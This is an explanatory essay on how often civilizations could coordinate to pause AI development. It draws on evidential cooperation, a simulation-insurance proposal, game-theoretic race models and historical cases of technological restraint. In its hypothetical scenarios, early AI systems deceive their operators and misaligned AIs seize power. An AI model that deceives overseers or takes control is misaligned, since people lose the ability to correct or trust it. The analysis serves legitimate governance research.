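# How often technological civilizations could coordinate to slow their own AI development

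## What is being asked, and why does the answer matter?

Artificial intelligence (AI) on Earth is improving quickly, and some of the people who build it worry that they could lose control of a capable enough system. One common proposal is to build AI more slowly, so that research on controlling it has time to catch up. Whether humanity can do this is a question about human politics, but species elsewhere in the universe may also build powerful AI, and they may also want to slow down. How many of them could make themselves do it, and stay slow for long enough to matter?

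Nobody has observed another civilization, so the two planets in this example are invented. On planet A, one council governs the whole species. It sees early AI systems deceive their operators and closes the large computing centres for a hundred years, while its scientists work out how to build a machine that reliably does what its makers intend. On planet B, six rival powers see the same deceptions. All six would rather wait, but none can see inside the others' laboratories, and each is afraid of coming last. After eleven years, the most anxious of them switches on a system that nobody understands.

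B's inhabitants could be as cautious as A's, with the same fears and evidence, and still have no way to act on them together.

### Terms

A civilization here is a species or group of species with enough science and industry to build advanced AI. Planet A carried out a pause, which is a deliberate halt to the development of more capable AI by everyone able to continue it. If five of B's six powers stop and one continues, B has not paused. A slowdown is a deliberate reduction, short of a halt, in the rate at which AI becomes more capable. A recession or chip shortage that reduced the rate just as much would not count, because nobody chose it. Pauses and slowdowns are both forms of restraint, which means not developing or using a technology that one could develop and has some reason to want.

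A capable actor is any state, firm or group that could build dangerous AI if it chose to. In a rivalrous civilization, such as planet B or Earth, several independent powers could each build advanced AI. In a unified civilization, a single political order can make and enforce a decision for everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the strongest form of this a "singleton". A unified civilization may still contain many capable actors, such as competing firms, but a single authority can order all of them to stop.

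Finally, a civilization's successor is whatever controls its resources after its AI transition, whether that is AI, altered descendants of the species or the species itself. Planet A's successor might be its own inhabitants, still in control of their machines, while Planet B's might be an AI with aims that no inhabitant of B would recognise.

### What has to go right

A slowdown that does its job has to meet four conditions.

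The civilization must notice the danger before it builds an AI system it cannot switch off. This is difficult because weak systems tend to fail in harmless ways, and a system clever enough to be dangerous may also be able to behave well during tests.

To slow down, a civilization must also want to, and noticing the risk may not be enough. Some species might decide to accept the risk because powerful AI might cure diseases and win wars. A ruler with ten years left to live would miss any such benefits if they were delayed by thirty.

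A slowdown in AI development requires every capable actor to comply. Persuading most of them achieves little if a single holdout is close to completing the technology, and those who agreed will know this. Much therefore depends on verification, the means of checking that the other parties are keeping the agreement.

Compliance also has to last as long as the safety work takes, which nobody can know in advance. If the work needs thirty years and the pause breaks down after ten, the race resumes, quite possibly with better computers.

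A civilization must meet all of these conditions to slow down enough, so the share that succeed cannot be larger than the share that meet the hardest condition, and it may be much smaller.

### Cooperation without contact

Planet A is too far away for us to help, trade with or hear from, so for most purposes its fate is a curiosity. It has practical consequences only for people who study acausal cooperation, in which agents who cannot interact cooperate by each acting on what its own choice implies about the choices of similar agents.

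*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) makes the idea less strange with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must reply "C" or "D" without consulting one another. Replying C gives each of the other nineteen $2, while replying D gives the sender $5. A player earns $5 more by replying D whatever the others do, so D is the rational choice under standard game theory. But if all twenty reply D, they get $5 each, when they could have had $38 each by all replying C.

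Now suppose Hofstadter also tells the players that he picked them because they think alike about odd problems like this one. A player who chooses C then has some reason to expect that the others, working through the same argument, will choose it too. Cooperating is the better choice if it raises each other player's probability of cooperating by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

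Oesterheld sets the game in a very large universe, where many beings presumably reason much as humans do. His example is an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can produce either one more unit of what she values or 100 units of what distant agents value, such as art or science. Elsewhere, an art lover has run out of interesting things to make but could easily relieve a great deal of suffering. Neither can affect the other, but if they think alike, each one's generosity is evidence of the other's, and both get more of what they value. Oesterheld concludes that all such cooperators should pursue the same weighted sum of everybody's goals. Later work calls this evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL.

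People can reject the argument on many grounds. Someone who thinks only the effects of a choice should count will reply D, and someone who does not care what happens in distant galaxies has nothing to gain. Specialists also disagree about how much attention ECL deserves. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that did some of the early work, says in its *Overview* that ECL is not a current priority, while the research institute Forethought, in *Moral public goods are a big deal*, tentatively favours encouraging it.

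Anyone who accepts the argument needs to know whose goals to include in the sum, and that could depend on whether civilizations slow their AI development. Oesterheld points out that evolution is only the first influence on those goals. Some civilizations may destroy themselves before they shape their part of the universe. He expects many of those that last to eventually create superintelligent AI, whose values may differ from its makers' because it may be hard to program an AI to pursue one's goals. On planet B, the machine holds the resources, so only it can return a favour.

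Lukas Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* considers evolved aliens and misaligned AIs separately. A misaligned AI is one whose values are very different from what the species that first built it intended, so an alien AI that faithfully serves its makers is aligned, however strange the makers are. Humans probably have more in common with evolved aliens than with misaligned AIs, both in their minds and in the decisions they face, so a human choice is better evidence about what the aliens will do than about what the AIs will do. Finnveden would be surprised if either group's values deserved more than half the weight of one's own, and he is unsure whether the AIs' values deserve any.

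The weight of each group in the sum depends on how strongly its members' choices correlate with one's own and on how many members it has. To illustrate the effect of group size with invented numbers, suppose there are a thousand civilizations, and each is succeeded either by something that shares its values, with a weight of 0.4, or by a misaligned AI, with a weight of 0.04. If 500 civilizations keep their values in charge, those values outweigh the misaligned AIs' by 200 to 20. If only 50 do, the AIs' values outweigh theirs by 38 to 20. As Finnveden notes, many misaligned AIs might not care about distant places or accept ECL at all, which would reduce their total weight.

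### Insurance between civilizations

A dispute on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, shows the dependence on frequency more plainly, because there the frequency affects how much is owed.

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposed that civilizations that survive their AI transition should insure those that do not. The survivors would settle a large part of the universe and use a small fraction of it to simulate young civilizations about to build AI. A newly built AI could not tell these simulations from reality. If an AI seizes power in a simulation and leaves its makers alive and free, the simulators would give it ten real planets. If it harms them, the best it could expect is a server to run on. An AI that seizes power in the real world therefore has a reason to spare its makers, because by doing so it gives up one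 planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is simulated.

Matolcsi says openly that the reward of ten planets is a made-up number, but its size matters little. The share of civilizations that survive, *s*, matters much more. If each survivor runs *n* simulations, there are *ns*/(1 − *s*) simulated takeovers for every real one. An AI that values planets in proportion to their number will spare its makers if ten times that ratio is more than one, so each survivor has to run at least (1 − *s*)/(10*s*) simulations. At ten planets per simulation, each survivor gives up (1 − *s*)/*s* planets, ignoring the resources needed for the computers. A larger reward would reduce the number of simulations needed but leave this total unchanged. If half of all civilizations survive, each survivor gives up one planet. If one in a hundred survives, each gives up 99. Even if only one in a million survives,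 each gives up about a million planets, a tiny fraction of the several galaxies it would own.

However, an AI may need more than a planet as compensation for leaving its makers' world intact. Sparing that world might delay the AI's expansion into space, and each year the expansion of the universe puts some galaxies permanently out of reach. Matolcsi estimates that an AI loses at most one part in a hundred million of the reachable resources for each year of delay. If one civilization in a hundred survives, the survivors would have to give up about a millionth of their resources to compensate for a year's delay. If fewer than about one in a hundred million survive, even everything they own would not be enough.

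Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is pessimistic about humanity's prospects with AI, thinks the number of survivors may be that small or smaller. In remarks that Matolcsi quotes, he warns that giving humanity a 20% chance of survival doesn't imply that 20% of civilizations in its position survive. The outcome may already be nearly certain, and the 20% may only reflect ignorance of what it is. Soares illustrates this with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which history constantly branches. If humanity needs 75 lucky coin flips to succeed, only about one branch in 4 × 10²² succeeds, and the successful branches would struggle to buy a single star for all the others.

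Matolcsi answers that the pool of insurers could start from humanity's position 200 years ago rather than its present one, so that it includes versions of humanity that became more coordinated and competent. By the same logic, it could include other species.

That reply depends on the other members of the pool. If most species can stop a race once they see where it leads, there are many insurers, and the pool is sound even though humanity is a poor risk. But perhaps hardly any can stop, and perhaps AI is so difficult that no species survives without stopping. Each new species would then add a claim to the pool and almost no money. A species that coordinates well also has less need of insurance and may not want to join. Soares's other objections, such as that survivors may prefer to spend their wealth on something else, would hold however many survivors there were.

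### Two limits

ECL and the insurance scheme both depend on how many civilizations end up with a successor that shares their values, which is different from how many slow down. Planet A's scientists might work for a century and still fail to build an AI that shares their values, or its council might use the century to make its own rule permanent. Planet B might still get such a successor if AI that does what its makers intend turns out to be easy to build.

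Suppose a fifth of civilizations slow down, and a good successor follows in 60% of those cases and 10% of the others. Then 20% of all civilizations get a good successor, and most of those civilizations had slowed down. If the rates were instead 95% and 90%, about 91% would get one, and slowing down would hardly affect the total. How much the frequency of slowdowns matters therefore depends on how hard the technical problem is, which nobody on Earth yet knows.

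The evidence is also thin, and more research on human history can only partly fix that. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* faces the same difficulty in asking whether humanity's descendants would use the resources of space better than other civilizations would, which affects how much is lost if humanity dies out and others settle the space instead. It quotes Anthony DiGiovanni's 2021 observation that humans are "only one sample from the distribution of potentially space-colonizing species". History offers many states, treaties and abandoned weapons to study, but they all involve one species, and often the same few governments. The most relevant case, humanity's own attempt to slow AI, is still going on, so its outcome is unknown.

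## When do rivals have reason to hold back?

Part of the question can be answered without a historical record. If we know what two rivals stand to gain and lose, we can use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out whether either has a reason to hold back. The answer is the same for powers on another planet as for human governments if their gains and losses are the same.

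People who think an AI pause is hopeless usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In the standard story, police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, no matter what the other does, so both betray, although both would have done better if both had stayed silent. If an AI race has this structure, each power will keep building AI regardless of what its rival does, and will break any agreement to pause if it can get away with it.

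In an assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. The game is also called a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone, and neither wants to be left waiting for the stag while the other hunts rabbits. Both holding back and both racing are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both to race.

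### How danger changes the game

The game two rivals are playing can depend on how dangerous they think AI is. In an example with invented payoffs, two powers each choose whether to pause or race. If both pause, each gets 6. If either races, disaster comes with probability *d* and leaves everyone with nothing. If there is no disaster, a lone racer gets 10 and its rival gets 1, while two racers get 5 each. The table gives one power's average payoff, allowing for the chance of disaster.

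| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 6 | 1 × (1 − *d*) |
| **Race** | 10 × (1 − *d*) | 5 × (1 − *d*) |

If AI is perfectly safe, *d* is zero. If its rival pauses, a power then gets 10 by racing and 6 by pausing. If its rival races, it gets 5 by racing and 1 by pausing. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which both powers race and get 5 each, although each would get 6 if both paused.

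If a rival pauses, racing is better than pausing only when 10(1 − *d*) is more than 6, which means *d* is below 0.4. Above that, a power that is sure its rival will pause should pause too. But a power that expects its rival to race should still race, because 5(1 − *d*) is more than 1 − *d* unless disaster is certain. The rival's racing already exposes everyone to the disaster, and holding back would not prevent it. When *d* is above 0.4, mutual pausing and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

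At *d* = 0.6, pausing yields 6 if the rival pauses and 0.4 if it races, while racing yields 4 if the rival pauses and 2 if it races. Pausing is therefore better by 2 if the rival pauses and worse by 1.6 if it races, so a power should pause if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is above 1.6/3.6, or about 44%. This threshold is 67% at *d* = 0.5 and 17% at *d* = 0.8. Katzke and Futerman (2024) conclude from this kind of reasoning in *The Manhattan Trap* that verification can be far from perfect and still sustain an agreement if both sides see mutual racing as much worse than mutual restraint.

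The threshold is 0.4 because winning alone is worth 4 more than a mutual pause and disaster is worth 6 less, and 4/(4 + 6) is 0.4. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, derives the same rule. For a power that considers disaster nine times as bad as winning is good, a mutual pause becomes stable once the chance of disaster passes 10%. If it considers disaster 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The essay responds to a post by Hunter Ash, who argued that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI, because a power that has held back cannot retaliate by building its own AI after a rival switches one on. Ash thought restraint made sense only for people who put the chance of doom "well north of 50%". Under the essay's rule, the threshold is 50% only for someone who thinks disaster is exactly as bad as victory is good.

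The rule does not include the loser's payoff, so fear of losing cannot by itself turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. It does make assurance harder. If the loser in the example gets 0 instead of 1, which makes defeat as bad as disaster, a power at *d* = 0.6 has to be 50% sure that its rival will hold back, rather than 44%.

Katzke and Futerman describe a cautious state that is not confident its rival will hold back. The state is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost everything, and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the state holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that its rival will build superintelligence instead. The rival would then either lose control of it or gain total command, and the state considers these outcomes equally bad. A state that cares only about its own survival will build, because it sees a 10%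 risk of disaster from building and a 20% risk from holding back.

Holding back is harder to justify when there are more rivals. Each of the six powers on planet B needs all five others to pause, since one racer is enough to endanger everyone. With the payoffs above and *d* at 0.6, a power has reason to pause only if it is at least 44% sure that none of the others will race. If the others decide independently, being 80% sure that each will pause is not enough, because 0.8 to the fifth power is about 0.33. Each power would have to be about 85% sure of every other.

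### Playing more than once

Rivals who meet repeatedly can punish cheating, and this can make cooperation stable even in a prisoner's dilemma. The payoff is *T* (temptation) for racing while the rival pauses, *R* (reward) for mutual pausing, and *P* (punishment) for mutual racing. Suppose two powers play this game every year and both follow the grim trigger strategy, pausing until the other races and then racing forever.

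Let *δ* be the weight that a power puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. A power that always pauses gets *R* every year, which is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*) in total. A power that cheats gets *T* once and *P* in every later year, which is worth *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

Suppose AI is perfectly safe, and a year of racing is worth 10 to a side whose rival holds back (*T*) and 5 to a side whose rival also races (*P*), while a year in which both hold back is worth 6 to each (*R*). Both sides then have reason to keep holding back only if they value next year's payoff at least 0.8 times as much as this year's (*δ* ≥ 0.8). If racing instead carries a 20% chance of disaster each year (*d* = 0.2), and a disaster ruins only the year in which it happens, *T* falls to 8 and *P* to 4, and a *δ* of 0.5 is enough.

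*δ* depends on both patience and the chance that the game will continue for another year. Governments that value next year at 95% of this year, but see a 20% chance that the game will end first, have a *δ* of 0.76, which is below 0.8.

Slow detection raises the *δ* needed for cooperation. A power that can cheat for *k* years before anyone notices collects *T* in each of those years, so *δᵏ* has to reach the same threshold. If *δ* must be 0.8 when detection takes one year, it must be 0.93 when detection takes three. Under a grim trigger, one mistaken accusation also ends cooperation permanently. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models AI agreements while computing power keeps growing, suggests that repeated renewal could make agreement easier, and that false findings and private monitoring could make it harder.

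A larger difficulty is that an AI race may end in one move. If a rival can win everything by cheating before the next round, nobody will be able to punish it. Repeated interaction helps with earlier steps, such as admitting inspectors or limiting the size of computing centres, but much less with the last one. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled the United States and China, starting with a prisoner's dilemma in which each sabotages the other. Adding repeated play intensified the rivalry, as did adding the possibility of preemptive strikes. Conditions for cooperation appeared once the model included existential risks that accumulate over time.

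### Racing to the Precipice

Rivals who do race still have to decide how careful to be. Later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016).

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, capability affects who wins much more than skimping on safety does.

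In equilibrium, each team cuts safety until the better chance of winning no longer justifies the greater risk. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, reducing safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But with probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and then the reduction only adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The two effects balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is 1 or more, every team is completely safe.

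If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the largest risks. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and it is less careful when its lead is small. With a lead of Δ over the second team, it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

The next table shows the chance of disaster that these formulas give when *μ* is 2.

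| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams always increases the danger. Additional teams usually increase it too, but they can reduce it when capabilities are private and *μ* is high enough. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. The danger is always lowest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge only when *μ* and enmity are both low.

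This finding is a problem for anyone who hopes openness will calm a race, but it concerns knowledge of how capable rivals are. In an assurance game, a power instead needs to know whether its rivals are keeping the agreement. Inspectors may be unable to learn that, though, without also learning who is ahead and by how much.

The model assumes that some team always finishes building AI, so rivals cannot choose to leave it unbuilt. It can show how carelessly they would race, but not whether they would race at all.

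### Models of a moratorium

In several models from 2025 and 2026, rivals choose between going fast and holding back. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) consider two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets *A*, the second gets *B*, and both lose *c* if either accelerated. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance *x* of reaching AGI first, where *x* is less than half.

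Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore improves a country's prospects by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is less, they are in an assurance game. With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.2, the dividing line is *c* = 24.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. Under their formulas, if two equal rivals compete for a winner-takes-all prize with fairly predictable technology, a mutual pause is stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 1.6 times the benefit of a safe victory. A state would pause while its rival races only if it put the harm above about 8.9 times that benefit. Between these values the states are in an assurance game, in which each does better to pause if the other pauses and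 to race if the other races. The lower threshold falls to about 0.8 if the technology is half as predictable, because racing is then less certain to win. It also falls to about 0.8 if the loser instead keeps 30% of the prize.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also conclude that the race is an assurance game. They assign each country a payoff of 5 if neither races, and a payoff of 3 to a country that races alone, because they think a race is dangerous even for its winner. Katzke and Futerman name two such dangers besides losing control of the AI. Rivals might attack the project before it is finished, and whoever controls a superintelligence could overthrow their own government. Each of these dangers lowers the value of winning, so a smaller chance of losing control is enough to make a mutual pause stable.

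Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, appears to contradict this with a model in which a shared catastrophe deters nobody, however large it is. The first power to deploy AGI pays a cost *I* and wins a prize *V* if the AI is safe, which has probability *π*. If the AI is unsafe, both powers lose *D*. Each power expects the same loss from a catastrophe whether it goes first or second, so *D* doesn't affect its choice between them. If *π* is 0.5, *I* is 1 and the winner takes everything, each power will deploy as soon as the prize is worth more than 2. But if *D* is 20, deploying benefits the power on balance only if the prize is worth more than 22. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", and a larger *D* widens it.

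The two sets of results are compatible. In Tan's model, each power chooses between going first and letting the other go first, so a mutual pause is never an option. In the worked example, too, a power that expects its rival to race should race, whatever the danger. Tan makes a similar distinction, saying that the powers in Abraham and colleagues' model choose before the race begins, while those in Tan's model are already racing.

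The distinction affects what to expect from a warning shot, an AI disaster small enough to survive. If such a disaster raised both sides' estimate of *d* from 0.3 to 0.6 in the worked example, a pause would become possible, but each side would still need reason to expect the other to pause. Tan predicts that warning shots will fail because the winner would still take everything.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses a simpler argument to model the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each economy's payoff is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so whoever pauses alone falls behind and is worse off. The formula has no term for disaster, so no amount of danger could change the result. The justification given is that domination by a rival is an immediate threat, while losing control of AI lies in the future. Some governments may well think this way, but the formula assumes that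 they give the danger no weight, and most of the disagreement is about whether they will give it any.

### Is it an arms race at all?

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued before most of these models appeared that people were too quick to call AI development an arms race. Unlike in an ordinary arms race, the winner may be the AI rather than one of the racers, in which case it makes no difference which country finished first.

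In Grace's version of the game, each player starts with ten units. Building uses up one, and a lone builder takes the other player's ten. If building also brings a 50% chance of destroying everything, building alone is worth −1 on average and mutual restraint is worth 0, so neither player has a reason to build first. But a player whose rival is building does better to build too, with an expected result of −6 rather than −10. These payoffs produce a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of destruction is below 45% and an assurance game when it is between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, neither player should build even if the other does, because the expected benefit of not being beaten is smaller than the one unit that building uses up. Grace compares cases like this to eating sand, which almost everyone avoids without a treaty because almost nobody wants to do it, and such coordination requires only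 accurate information.

She also questions whether a player should race just because its opponent does. In one of her models, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the opponent spends nothing on safety, and half of any safety work a player does also protects the opponent's AI. With the other values she chose, the player does best to spend everything on safety and give up any chance of winning. The worked example cannot produce this result because, in it, nothing the loser does makes the winner's AI safer.

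Grace (2026) notes in *An easy coordination problem?* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all run leading AI companies and all say that AI poses a huge risk. She asks whether, if the four agreed that they wanted to pause, they would really be unable to persuade the other people they needed, including China's leader, or to find a way to check compliance. She suspects that people assume coordination would be hard without saying why.

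One answer is that the people making the decisions disagree about *d*. Suppose that one power in the worked example puts it at 0.6 and the other at 0.2. The sceptic expects 8 from racing alone, so it will race whatever happens, and the worried power, knowing this, will race too. Two worried powers can also end up racing if each suspects the other of being a sceptic. Grace replies that convincing people is easier than it looks, and points out that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys already put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%. Whether that is high enough to justify holding back depends on the payoffs. By the rule above, the threshold is 10% for someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 20% for someone who thinks it is four times as bad.

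Rivals may also each think their own safety work is better than the other's, though at most one of them can be right. *D* then no longer cancels out of Tan's comparison and becomes a reason to race. If *D* is 20 and a power gives its own AI a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's 50%, the difference in safety adds 2 to what it expects to gain from going first. Tan calls this the saviour premium, and it is largest for the powers that fear catastrophe most.

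Unequal positions are another obstacle, because a pause may preserve a ranking that only the leader likes. Suppose mutual pausing were worth 9 to the leader and 3 to the laggard, instead of 6 each, and either could still get 10 by racing alone and surviving. The leader would be willing to pause once *d* passed 0.1, but the laggard only once it passed 0.7. Roussel and colleagues find a similar split when the laggard is less likely to win. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both sides behaved alike, and both think a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe victory would be good. By their formulas, the leader should pause even if the laggard races, and the laggard should race, a situation they call Subversion.

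The leader could win the laggard's agreement by sharing what it has. In the example, a transfer of 3 would bring the threshold back to 0.4 for both. Tan recommends sharing the prize for a related reason. Verification can keep rivals calm while AGI is far away, but near the end a laggard that learns it is about to lose may deploy whatever it has. It would have no reason to do this if the loser could count on half the prize. Such a promise is hard to make believable, though, because the winner of a winner-takes-all race may be strong enough to break it.

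Perhaps the most serious reply to Grace is that the gains from AI may come long before the danger. Nobody profits from eating a little sand, but a country that builds somewhat better AI each year gets richer and better armed. Abraham and colleagues include these interim gains in a second model, in which AGI arrives in each round with a fixed probability. With the earlier numbers and *c* at 34, a country facing a cautious rival does 10 units better by not accelerating, counting only the final prize. If acceleration also earns it one extra unit in each year before AGI arrives, and the chance of arrival is 3% a year, it can expect about 32 extra units, so it accelerates. Holding back becomes the better choice only when the chance is above about 9% a year. If a steady pace is instead more profitable before AGI arrives, then distant AGI makes cooperation easier.

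Grace suggests that specialised AI, for example in medicine, could provide many of the benefits of AI without the dangerous systems. To the extent that this works, rivals could pause development of those systems and still get these benefits in the meantime. This approach works less well for military and commercial uses if they depend on the same general abilities that make AI dangerous.

Evidence that AI is dangerous may also be evidence that it is powerful. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that governments alarmed enough to take safety seriously would also realise that economic and military dominance was at stake. In the worked example, raising *d* from 0.2 to 0.6 makes a pause stable if the prize for a lone racer stays at 10. If the same evidence doubles the prize to 20, racing alone is still worth 8,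 and the threshold for a stable pause rises to 0.7.

These replies answer Grace's question about what makes coordination difficult, but they do not show that it is impossible. Several of the obstacles would shrink if rivals shared their evidence about the danger or divided the benefits. Grace is right that we cannot conclude anything from calling AI an arms race until someone has put values on the payoffs.

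### What carries over to other species

Every number in these models is either invented or a rough guess about humans, but the relations between the numbers apply to any rivals who can compare outcomes and act on their preferences. A mutual pause becomes stable when the rivals believe disaster is likely enough that the potential loss outweighs the potential gain. If one racer can endanger everyone, each additional rival makes it harder to be sure that all of them will hold back. A power that is certain its rival will race has no reason to hold back unless doing so lowers the danger or saves it enough effort.

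The thresholds depend on what a species wants. Two species could face the same technical problem, with the same 30% chance of disaster, and be in different games. If rivals in one species think disaster is only as bad as victory is good, their threshold is 50% and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If rivals in the other think disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, their threshold is 10% and they are in an assurance game. Species could differ just as widely in patience, enmity, and the share of the prize that a winner leaves to the loser. Rivals who reason alike and know it might cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma, by the superrational argument that Hofstadter put to his twenty players.

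In an assurance game, two powers with identical payoffs may both pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do. Each bases that expectation partly on the other's past behavior, including whether the other has ever given up something it badly wanted to build.

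## How often have humans given up technologies they could have built?

Humans have left many inventions unbuilt, including some that people at the time thought inevitable. The Soviet Union cancelled an early national computer network called OGAS. Engineers gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft. Nobody built the ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Two projects have collected cases like these and studied why they happened.

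### Two collections of cases

*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by AI law and governance researcher Matthijs Maas, names about twenty technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never pursued. It includes cases where they did so for almost any reason. Maas has said that his working list had about 160 candidates, many of which still needed much more analysis.

Some of these cases were not really restraint. Weavers worked for five thousand years without the flying shuttle, introduced in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. English investors ignored mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. In a few cases, though, Maas finds that governments held back because of real concern about risks, treaties, their standing abroad or public pressure. He concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than one would expect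 from rational self-interest.

AI Impacts, the research group for which Katja Grace wrote her essay on slowing down AI, used a narrower definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for actors who could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms to others. The researchers gathered candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then picked promising ones to study. By October 2023, *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three cases that Jeffrey Heninger had investigated and eleven plausible ones that the project had not investigated. The eleven include airships and genetic engineering of humans.

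Heninger's three cases are nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine works. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa says that such trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives. The first covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. Korzekwa suggests that regulators are cautious partly because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good.

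He thinks the biggest reason to doubt all three cases is that the people who could have acted might not have gained much. A faster vaccine would have been worth a great deal to the world, but perhaps not to Pfizer or Moderna, which would have sold about as many doses anyway.

### Restraint by biologists

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and give people cancer. The biochemist Paul Berg gathered a small group in April 1974, and in July they published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to hold off until an international conference could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.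 In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed on precautions that allowed the work to resume.

Any laboratory with the right materials could have gone ahead, but they all held off for about seven months. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes an earlier meeting at which Francis Black of Yale warned that even safety measures would mean fewer grants and slower progress against cancer, and said that researchers ought to accept some risk. Berg and his colleagues also had their own interests to protect. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later recollection that scientists "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

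The moratorium was also easier to keep than a treaty, because no government had to trust another. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, contrast Asilomar, which individual scientists organised, with the Biological Weapons Convention, which states negotiated and which took effect a month later. European biologists also exercised restraint. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, describe how the European Molecular Biology Organization helped to shape guidelines on both continents, which presumably gave scientists less reason to move risky experiments abroad. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, even argues that local regulation around Boston made the commercial biotechnology industry possible there.

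Human cloning is a longer-lasting case. After Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, many laboratories and fertility clinics could have tried to clone a person. As far as anyone knows, none has produced a baby. The company Clonaid announced one in 2002 but never offered evidence. Dozens of countries have banned human cloning, though the United States has no federal ban. Grace points out that countries have held back from both cloning and genetically modifying people without an explicit agreement. But few people want a clone, since infertile couples usually have other options. Dolly was also the only lamb born from 277 cloned embryos, a failure rate that would be unacceptable in humans.

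Heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants inherit, is more tempting because it might prevent disease. In 2015, leading biologists, including some who had called for the 1974 moratorium, urged scientists not to try it in patients yet. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A few foreign scientists had known of his plans and had not made them public. A third edited child had been born by the time a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. No other edited children had come to light by 2025, when several American start-ups said they were working towards editing embryos.

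Only three gene-edited children were born in a decade, which most people would call successful restraint. But nobody caught He Jiankui in time to prevent any of the births. The world could tolerate this failure because the harm was limited to the families involved.

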